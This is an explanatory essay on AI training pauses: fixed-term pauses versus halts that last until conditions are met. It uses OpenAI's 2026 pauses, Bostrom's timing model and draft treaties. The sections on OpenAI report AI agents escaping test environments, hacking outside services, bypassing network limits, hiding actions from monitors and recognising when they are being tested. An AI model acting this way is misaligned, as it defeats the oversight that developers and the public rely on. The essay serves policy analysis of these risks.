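# Fixed-Term AI Pauses and Halts That Last Until Conditions Are Met

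## How a pause on AI training can begin and end

An AI pause is a stop to the training of AI models, usually frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies build these models in training runs, which are long computations on large numbers of specialised chips. People who favour a pause disagree about when it should start, whom it should bind and how it should end. Some want a written end date from the outset, while others want training to stay stopped until somebody has shown that it can safely resume, however long that takes.

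### What stops, and who can stop it

If companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do now, as Rodriguez (2026) pointed out in an explanatory episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In a 2023 debate among forecasters and campaigners on AI risk, participants defined the limit by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the summary of the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, governments would ban models above some level, such as any that took more training compute than OpenAI's GPT-4. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator, and states would enforce the ban by tracking high-performance chips.

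In practice, the line between training and use is less clear. In the pre-training stage, a model learns from a huge body of data, and in the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, developers set it tasks and reward good results. A company can stop one stage and continue the other. It can also restrict use by stopping its own staff from running a finished model with tools such as code execution or internet access. A ceiling on training compute that rises slowly over the years, which Rodriguez calls a speed limit, is not a pause because training never stops.

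The usual reason for wanting a pause is that models can do more than their makers can check. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It added that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that continues, capabilities could outpace oversight even faster, although the institute said it was highly uncertain about this. A pause would give the people working on oversight time to catch up.

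A company can stop its own training runs overnight. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, and in November Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The weakness of such a pause is that rivals keep training. A legislature can bind every company in its territory by statute, and a president, ministry or regulator can do the same by order where existing law allows it. States can bind one another by treaty. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, proposes that governments prepare the technical means for a coordinated halt in advance.

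No government appears to have ordered such a halt by early December 2026. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require measures such as testing and incident reports, but they do not limit how quickly models may improve, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard noted. Britain wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It is putting that agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

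### Five questions about the ending

Every plan to stop AI training has terms for ending the pause, even if they are unwritten. These terms cover whether the pause has an end date, whether ending it depends on passing a test, who judges the test, what happens by default, and whether a party can leave early.

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. The best-known example is the six-month pause that an open letter asked for in 2023. A conditional halt, such as the one proposed in the 2025 statement on superintelligence, has no end date and lasts until someone judges that the stated conditions hold. The conditions can be technical, such as evidence that a model stays within its instructions, or political, such as public consent.

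A mixed design sets both an end date, T, and conditions for ending the pause, which are met at some time C. If the pause ends when the date arrives *or* the conditions are met, it ends at min(T, C), so it can't run past T. If it ends only when the date has arrived *and* the conditions are met, it ends at max(T, C). The pause then lasts at least until T and could go on forever, since the conditions may never be met.

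If a pause begins or ends when a test is met, rather than on a set date, someone has to judge whether the test has been met. The judge could be the AI company itself, an outside auditor, a government agency or a conference of states. Rodriguez complains that each AI company currently sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes.

Two pauses of the same length can differ greatly in their default, which is what happens if nobody takes a decision. Parliaments deadlock and committees delay often enough that this case is worth planning for. Under a fixed-term pause, training resumes by default, so supporters of the pause have to assemble a new majority or a new agreement to keep it in force. Under a conditional halt, training stays stopped until the people who want it back obtain a finding in their favour. Veto players, the people or bodies whose consent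 is needed to change an existing rule, make the difference larger because any one of them can protect the default by doing nothing.

Early exit matters most in treaties, where a withdrawal clause can let one party leave after giving notice. If the notice period is three months, a government can leave a halt "until the conditions are met" about three months after deciding to, even if they haven't been met.

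Two further devices come from ordinary legislation. A sunset clause makes a law or agreement expire on a set date unless somebody renews it, so a fixed-term pause in statute is in effect a ban with a sunset clause. A review clause also sets a date, but only for a body to reconsider the rule, which stays in force if that body decides nothing.

| | Date? | Test? | Who judges? | If nobody decides | Early exit? |
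|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-term pause** | Yes | No | Nobody | Training resumes | Only if the terms allow it |
| **Conditional halt** | No | Yes | Company, auditor, agency or states | Training stays stopped | Only if the terms allow it |
| **Mixed design** | Yes | Yes | As for a conditional halt | Depends on how date and test combine | Only if the terms allow it |
| **Sunset clause** | Yes, for expiry | No | Whoever can renew | The rule lapses | Separate matter |
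| **Review clause** | Yes, for the review | Optional | The reviewing body | The rule stays | Separate matter |
| **Withdrawal clause** | Notice period only | Sometimes | The departing party | The party stays bound | Yes, after notice |

### OpenAI's two pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In early August OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued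 throughout.

OpenAI's "two-week pause" was probably not a fixed-term pause. OpenAI gave the length afterwards, and it described the purpose as taking "the time necessary" to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and security. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone had set the length beforehand. A length reported only afterwards is little evidence of what ended a pause.

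The pause on the large run is a clearer case of a conditional halt, though a voluntary one. OpenAI set no end date. It would hold the run back while it tested smaller ones, checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI alone would judge whether it had done enough, and the run would stay stopped by default, but nothing prevented the company from changing its mind. The halt ended on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

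It is hard to say whether OpenAI met its own condition. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI explained that it had restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. Those requirements concerned the training environment, but the August wording had also asked for evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI offered some from a simulated test, which used bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI named no score that would have kept the run on hold, and Rodriguez adds that safety testers found Astra could tell around half the time that it was in a test. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

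The September pause was broader. During a training run, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This time the company explicitly stated a condition for ending the pause. It would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to its statement in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The company also expected to have to pause again.

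Again there was no date, and the test was whether the company was confident. Outsiders cannot check that the way they can check whether a company has installed a safeguard.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI had directed teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments, and they succeeded by finding unknown flaws in open-source software and faults in OpenAI's own configurations, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The company then patched the software, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted eleven days, which puts the start at 20 September, although the Los Angeles Times reported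 that the decision came on the 25th.

The September test was more substantial than its wording suggested, because OpenAI attacked its own defences and repaired what broke. Its weakness was that OpenAI also judged the result. On 23 October, the company announced that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. The day before that announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

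Both episodes show that a company can pause training until a condition is met and resume within weeks. They are weak evidence about laws or treaties, because the people who stopped the training could restart it themselves, without needing a legislative majority or a foreign government's agreement. They also had a strong reason to restart quickly, since OpenAI later said that the September pause had set it back against competitors.

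### Conditions for starting and conditions for ending

"Conditional pause" can mean a pause that begins when a condition is met or one that ends when a condition is met, and people debating pauses often switch between the two meanings.

OpenAI's August pause had a starting condition based on what the model could do and an ending condition based on the protections around it. The company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold called "Critical". In hacking, a model crosses this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point.

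OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the starting condition was better established after the pause than before it. This is not inconsistent, because a capability does not fade while people wait. But an ending test cannot simply be the starting test in reverse, because a rule to stop when models have a capability and resume when they lack it might never let anyone resume.

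Companies' promises have mostly covered when a pause would start. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Both commitments suggest that a pause would end once safety or control caught up with capabilities, but neither specifies who would decide that this had happened.

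The same gap exists on a much smaller scale in OpenAI's new monitoring rules. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, but it described no equivalent rule for restarting it.

Different kinds of start and end can also be combined freely, as the plans in the 2023 debate show. The plan that Astral Codex Ten calls a simple pause starts now and ends on a set date. A "surgical" pause waits until dangerous AI is close, so that researchers have advanced models to study, and then lasts about as long as the leading country's head start. If China were two years behind, for example, the West would stop for just under two years. This plan has a conditional start and something close to a fixed term, yet one of the essays that Astral Codex Ten cites for it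 is titled *Aim For Conditional AI Pauses*. A "regulatory" pause can start at once and lasts until governments have set up an agency to monitor frontier models, which makes it a conditional halt with no starting condition.

Rodriguez describes a checkpoint system in which one rule sets both when a pause begins and when it ends. Companies continue development until a model reaches a dangerous capability. They must then prove that they can control it, or stop making it more powerful until they can. She likes that the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem does, but her first objection is that by the time a checkpoint triggers a pause, the dangerous model may already exist, and somebody could steal it. Addressing this would take an earlier trigger rather than a better test for ending the pause. Her second objection is that nobody yet has a convincing way to show that a model is safe, which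 an earlier trigger would not change.

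## The case for a pause with a fixed end date

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months", as quoted in the magazine Nautilus. Six months was the minimum, and the signatories gave no maximum, although people usually call the proposal the six-month pause.

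The signatories also wrote that nobody should develop powerful AI systems without confidence that the systems would do good and that people could manage the risks. That sentence sets no date, so on its own it describes a conditional halt. Combined with the demand for a six-month pause, it leaves open what should happen in month seven if nobody is confident yet. The signatories never had to settle this, because no laboratory stopped.

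Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing and adopting shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Six months was therefore closer to a guess at how long it takes to agree on rules than at how long it takes to make AI safe. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly.

The six months named in the pause letter ended on 22 September 2023. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank that had published the letter, marked the date with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). By then, more than 30,000 people had signed, the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. But Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who signed the letter, pointed out that no new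 laws had passed and that no major company had committed to being open about its training data.

That September, the institute recommended that companies register large accumulations of computing power, undergo rigorous audits, and prove their systems safe before getting a licence to deploy them. It did not recommend another six-month pause. The licences depended on meeting a condition, with no set date, so the best-known campaign for a dated pause had adopted a conditional approach by its own deadline. The date worked well as publicity. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had backed the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. But the episode provides very little evidence about fixed-term pauses, since nobody paused and nobody had to decide whether to resume.

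### Why supporters want a date

A fixed end date makes it clear when a pause is over. It is much harder to establish that a model is safe, and parties to a conditional halt could argue about it for years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that a rule allowing advanced AI only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the criteria precisely enough. A fixed date removes the need for such criteria in deciding when the pause ends. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody is training models during the pause, which is equally hard under either design.

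Supporters also expect a dated pause to be easier to sign, because each party knows how much it is giving up. Bostrom imagines American and Chinese projects that are evenly matched as dangerous systems come within reach. Neither is far enough ahead to slow down for safety on its own, but both might suspend large training runs for a finite period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest AI centres are idle. The two governments would not need to agree on what counts as safe, and neither would have to give the other a say over the restart. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because no government has signed such a suspension.

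Some of the simplicity that people attribute to a fixed end date comes from the halt being total. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed four ways to slow American AI development. The first and easiest was a mandatory "temporary pause" on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. But the paper described this pause as a stopgap until there are measures that allow training to resume, which makes it a conditional halt rather than a pause with a fixed end date.

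A fixed end date also limits the harm a pause can do if it turns out to be unnecessary. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent many of those deaths. On the extreme assumption that it would have prevented all of them from the first day, an unnecessary six-month delay would result in about 31 million preventable deaths, and a five-year delay in about 310 million. The end date does not limit the harm from resuming while the models are still dangerous.

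The strength of the argument therefore depends on how long safety work will take. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a longer slowdown. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Someone who shares Lifland's estimate could still accept a fixed end date if it were far enough away.

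Finally, a fixed end date means that those who want the limit to continue have to argue for it again on current evidence. If governments had turned the 2023 demand for a pause into a permanent ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, they would now be enforcing a limit that people chose before seeing any of the later models.

### The fear of a pause that never ends

Many people who would accept a short pause worry that it would become permanent. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett behind *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*) explained why this could happen in a 2023 essay. The means to train better models would keep improving during a pause, so lifting it would bring a sudden jump in capabilities, and a longer pause would make the jump bigger. People would foresee this and hesitate to resume, so they would extend the pause, perhaps repeatedly, or lift it very slowly.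 Barnett thinks either course would have much the same effect as an indefinite moratorium, even if no law declared one. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10–50%.

A range that wide shows little more than that he took the outcome seriously. He also relied on a trend in opinion. Before 2022, almost none of the people worried about AI risk were demanding immediate strict regulation, but by 2023 such demands were common. They have since grown louder, but nobody has yet imposed a temporary ban that could become permanent.

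Bostrom describes a second way for a pause to go on forever, which doesn't require a jump. People often discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future, so a government that has resolved to launch superintelligence in ten years may think "not today" when the day comes, and again on each new date. This can happen even if no individual is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades suits them, and by the time those decades have passed, others with their own reasons to wait have taken their place. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this where several parties can build the technology. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

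A fixed date removes that discretion only if the body cannot move the date. Barnett's argument is awkward for supporters of fixed terms because the indefinite pause he describes starts as a temporary one.

*AI pause will likely backfire* goes further, arguing that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny by an unacceptable amount. An end date partly addresses this risk because the legal mandate would lapse, but the inspectors, chip registers and surveillance powers might be harder to get rid of.

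### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's paper gives the most explicit argument about how long a pause should last. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched if they care about how many years they have left. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without it. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone, while a successful one would lead to medicine that lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

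If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can lower x. Let p₀ be the risk today and let research cut it by a fixed fraction g each year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g). Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The expected remaining years of life are then:

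E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance of surviving the launch and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch time is the one that makes E(t) largest:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. For three starting risks and three rates of safety progress, the formula gives these waits:

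| Risk today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| **50%** | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| **80%** | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. If research reduces the risk quickly, further waiting soon brings little benefit. If research works slowly and the initial risk is modest, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. In the basic version of Bostrom's model, caring less about the distant future lengthens the optimal wait and expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it, but neither changes the general pattern.

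The model's best launch date also leaves a good deal of danger. The remaining risk at that point equals (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever it was at the start. If research halves the risk every year, launching then has a 3.4% chance of killing everyone, and if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the chance is nearly 19%. These figures follow from counting only people already alive, as Bostrom says. He cites his own work from 2003, which found that even very long delays can be best if future generations count too. A reader who gives those generations weight has no reason to accept the short waits.

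Bostrom's later versions cover when to pause as well as for how long. Before AI with human-level general ability (AGI) exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors, so they make moderate progress. Once it exists, they can probe the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes they then make very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, moderate progress for several years and very little after that. Under those assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years and comes after the system exists but before companies deploy it widely. In several of his scenarios, it is also better to speed up development before AGI. The 2023 demand, by contrast, would have stopped training years before AGI existed.

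Bostrom also tries replacing the date with a test. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time safety work reduces the risk by a fifth, researchers run another test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best plan, the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing, which Bostrom says is "something no fixed delay can do". So as long as the tests are informative, the model that best supports a short pause does not support choosing its end in advance. Bostrom adds that decision-makers must also be willing to act on the results. Doubt that governments or companies would do so is a better reason to want a date than anything in the formula.

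### A ten-year pause built into chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on a much longer pause, which they call "hardwired". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it to Nautilus and summarised it in Mint with their colleague, the economist Barry Eichengreen.

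Under the plan, factories stop making AI chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but restrict the operations that training requires. One version has an approved model's design and learned parameters built into the circuit. Companies can already make such chips, but new models replace old ones so fast that the investment rarely pays off. A pause would solve that problem because the approved model would stay current for years. As the new chips arrive, governments retire the old ones so that nobody can use them to restart the race.

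In the meantime, inspectors would have to find and monitor existing chips. Fithian thinks this is manageable because chips are expensive and leave long paper trails. For example, a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment tells the tax authorities to claim the deduction. He estimates that training OpenAI's Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to disguise as ordinary use. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has stopped. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, but not for the full ten years.

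Holliday puts the length at "maybe 10 years", and the summary in Mint gives a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The figure is as much an estimate of how long the barrier would hold as a political choice of date, because each gain in efficiency lets a cheat manage with fewer chips. Suppose that a frontier model needs 100,000 chips today and that a state could hide 1,000, a number invented for this example. The pause would be safe until algorithms became 100 times more efficient. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, that would take 4.2 years. For the barrier to last ten years, the yearly gain would have to be only about 1.6 times, or inspectors would have to find all but a handful of the chips. This is why the proposal requires a thorough census and the retirement of old hardware.

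Under the plan, a treaty might allow training again after ten years, but by then the factories would be making inference-only chips and most of the old stock of training chips would be gone. Governments would have to rebuild their training capacity before they could resume. That helps prevent a sudden race on the final day, but it also weakens the promise that the pause will end on time.

The paper acknowledges that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that the companies whose models are approved at the start could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. It suggests letting some research continue in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips openly for declared work.

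### What builds up while training is stopped

The main objection to a fixed date is that developers would prepare for it. They would improve their algorithms, buy chips and collect data, then train something far more powerful as soon as the law allowed it. Much of this would happen under a conditional halt too, since the amount of preparation depends on how long the stop lasts. But a known date makes the preparation a safer investment. A company can order a data centre for 2031 if it knows training resumes in 2031, and investors may be less willing to pay for one if the halt ends only when a committee is satisfied.

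Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After t years, the accumulated improvements would let a fixed budget provide 3ᵗ times as much effective training. That is about 1.7 times as much after six months and 243 times as much after five years.

The assumed rate makes a large difference over long periods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several newer estimates, including one by Cottier and colleagues (2025), who found that the price of using AI at a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Even at the lowest of those rates, the price would fall by a factor of 3 in six months and about 59,000 in five years. That rate is too high for this purpose, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper, when companies change what they charge, and when developers use extra compute to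 train small models that are cheap to run. A halt on training would largely end the last of these.

Chips can accumulate as well. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months even while frontier development is paused.

| What improves | Assumed yearly factor | After six months | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
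| **Training algorithms** | 3 | 1.7 | 243 |
| **Price of a fixed ability, lowest estimate** | 9 | 3 | 59,049 |
| **Installed compute, in Gan's scenario** | 4 | 2 | 1,024 |

Together, the algorithms and the chips would give developers almost 250,000 times as much effective training compute after five years. That figure is not a forecast, because companies might not keep doubling their data centres for five years without new models to sell, and researchers would find fewer improvements if they couldn't test them in large training runs. A model with 243 times the effective compute also isn't 243 times as capable. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the speed of progress.

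The effects of a pause should be judged against what would have happened without one. Developers would have had the same improvements or better ones, and would have used them as they came, so a pause does not make AI in 2031 more powerful than it would otherwise have been. The danger is that five years of change arrive in a few months and that the world, as Bostrom worries, has had no chance to learn from weaker systems first.

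One reply is to keep the pause short. Algorithms would improve only about 1.7-fold during a six-month pause, which its supporters can accept. Supporters of a five-year pause need a further measure, such as a staged restart. If a government banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithms then improved 243-fold, a run of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP would reach the ability that the original ceiling was meant to prevent. The government would have to lower the ceiling every year during the pause and raise it gradually afterwards, so some of the rules would have to stay in force after the pause's end date.

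The hardwired plan goes further by stopping chips from accumulating. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, judges a halt to new chip production feasible because so few firms are involved. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic. Frontier AI chips currently can't be made in secret because the factories are so large and complex. Stopping production would address the third row of the table but not the first, since people can devise better algorithms without new chips.

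Accumulating compute can also break a pause before its end date. Gan models two rival powers, with the follower six months behind. At the start of a pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, which leaves time to detect the cheating and respond. As compute grows, that time falls to 5.7 months after two years, so each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. After 18.9 months, in his example, the monitoring costs more than the cooperation is worth. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

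Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates of what America or China can do. Still, supporters of a fixed term can use his result to argue, without relying on fears of a permanent ban, that ending a pause on an agreed day is better than letting it collapse when one side no longer trusts the other. The result also counts against long pauses that let compute grow. Gan applies his test to Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which America and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Five years is well beyond every limit in his example, so the plan would need cheaper monitoring, more joint safety research or slower growth in compute.

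There is little direct evidence that a technology leaps ahead after a pause. AI Impacts, a research group, considered whether other technologies had developed an overhang, meaning unused potential that produces a jump once people are free to exploit it, and found that they had not. A reader replied that AI may be different because its bottleneck may be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. In many other fields the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on the historical record.

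OpenAI's eleven-day pause does not help much either. If improvement is threefold each year, eleven days bring a gain of about 3%, which is far too small to notice.

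## The case for a halt that lasts until conditions are met

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no time limit and would end only when there was both "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures.

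*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin's (2026) announcement of the statement for the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Companies could keep building models below that level.

The signatories described their demand differently. One wrote in Asia Times that they were calling for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions fit a conditional halt, which works like a ban until someone can meet the conditions and like a safety standard after that.

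The prohibition stays in force until both conditions are met, and the signatories named nobody to judge whether they have been. "Will be done safely" is a stricter test than "can be done safely", because a company in a hurry might not use a safe method even if one exists. Many of the same people endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has the same two conditions but uses "can" instead of "will".

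Public buy-in looks easier to measure. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted it prohibited until proven safe when asked to choose between two opposing statements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). But these figures measure support for the prohibition, and a government deciding whether to lift it would need to poll people on a different question.

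Poll results can depend heavily on the question asked. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the 2025 announcement that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure apparently includes everyone who did not pick the status quo of unregulated development, which 5% supported. A government that used polls as a test would have to settle the wording, the required majority and the countries to survey before it knew the results.

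### A treaty without an end date

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that superintelligence built too early would cause human extinction, published a draft treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ceiling is low enough that nobody could repeat the training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although people could keep using the model. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise let smaller runs reach the same abilities.

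Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single, globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

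World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment or for preventing a few people from gaining too much power. The details, they write, remain open to debate.

These conditions appear in the explanation of the plan but not in the draft articles on revision and duration. Article XV makes the agreement "of unlimited duration". Under Article XIV, an Executive Council can amend it by consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China. In law, the halt would end when both governments agreed to end it, whatever alignment researchers had achieved, and either government could prolong it by refusing. The conditions would guide that decision but would not be binding. The council must also hold a review conference every three years, but the halt continues if the conference decides nothing.

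A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but withdrawing would not restore its freedom to train AI. Arms-control treaties often include that formula. Unusually, this treaty would also require the departing country to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment during the notice period, or make them permanently inoperable. If the country later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

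This may well fail against a great power. A government determined to leave the agreement could keep its chips, and the others would then have to decide whether to attack a country with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, but left it out of the draft.

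### Why the halt might need to be long

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last for decades, mainly because alignment is probably a hard problem and people will find it difficult to be sure they have solved it. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race but might not be enough. Since experts disagree about how hard the problem is, governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the work goes well. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, leaders would need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

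Bostrom's case for a short pause relies partly on using human-level AI to help with safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work. The first such systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and building more capable ones would bring back the danger the research is meant to remove. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or researchers would have to get useful work out of unaligned ones.

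The central argument for a conditional halt is that nobody knows how long the safety work will take, so any date is a guess. Supporters of a test don't need to know whether Bostrom or Scher is right about the pace of research, as long as they can use the test to determine when the work is finished.

### One year or ten

Suppose the safety work will take either one year or ten, with equal odds, and nobody can know in advance which. A three-year pause wastes two years if the work takes one, and ends seven years early if the work takes ten. Moving the date only trades one error for the other. A ten-year pause never ends too soon, but it has an even chance of wasting nine years. A halt that ends as soon as a perfect test shows the work is finished avoids both errors and lasts 5.5 years on average.

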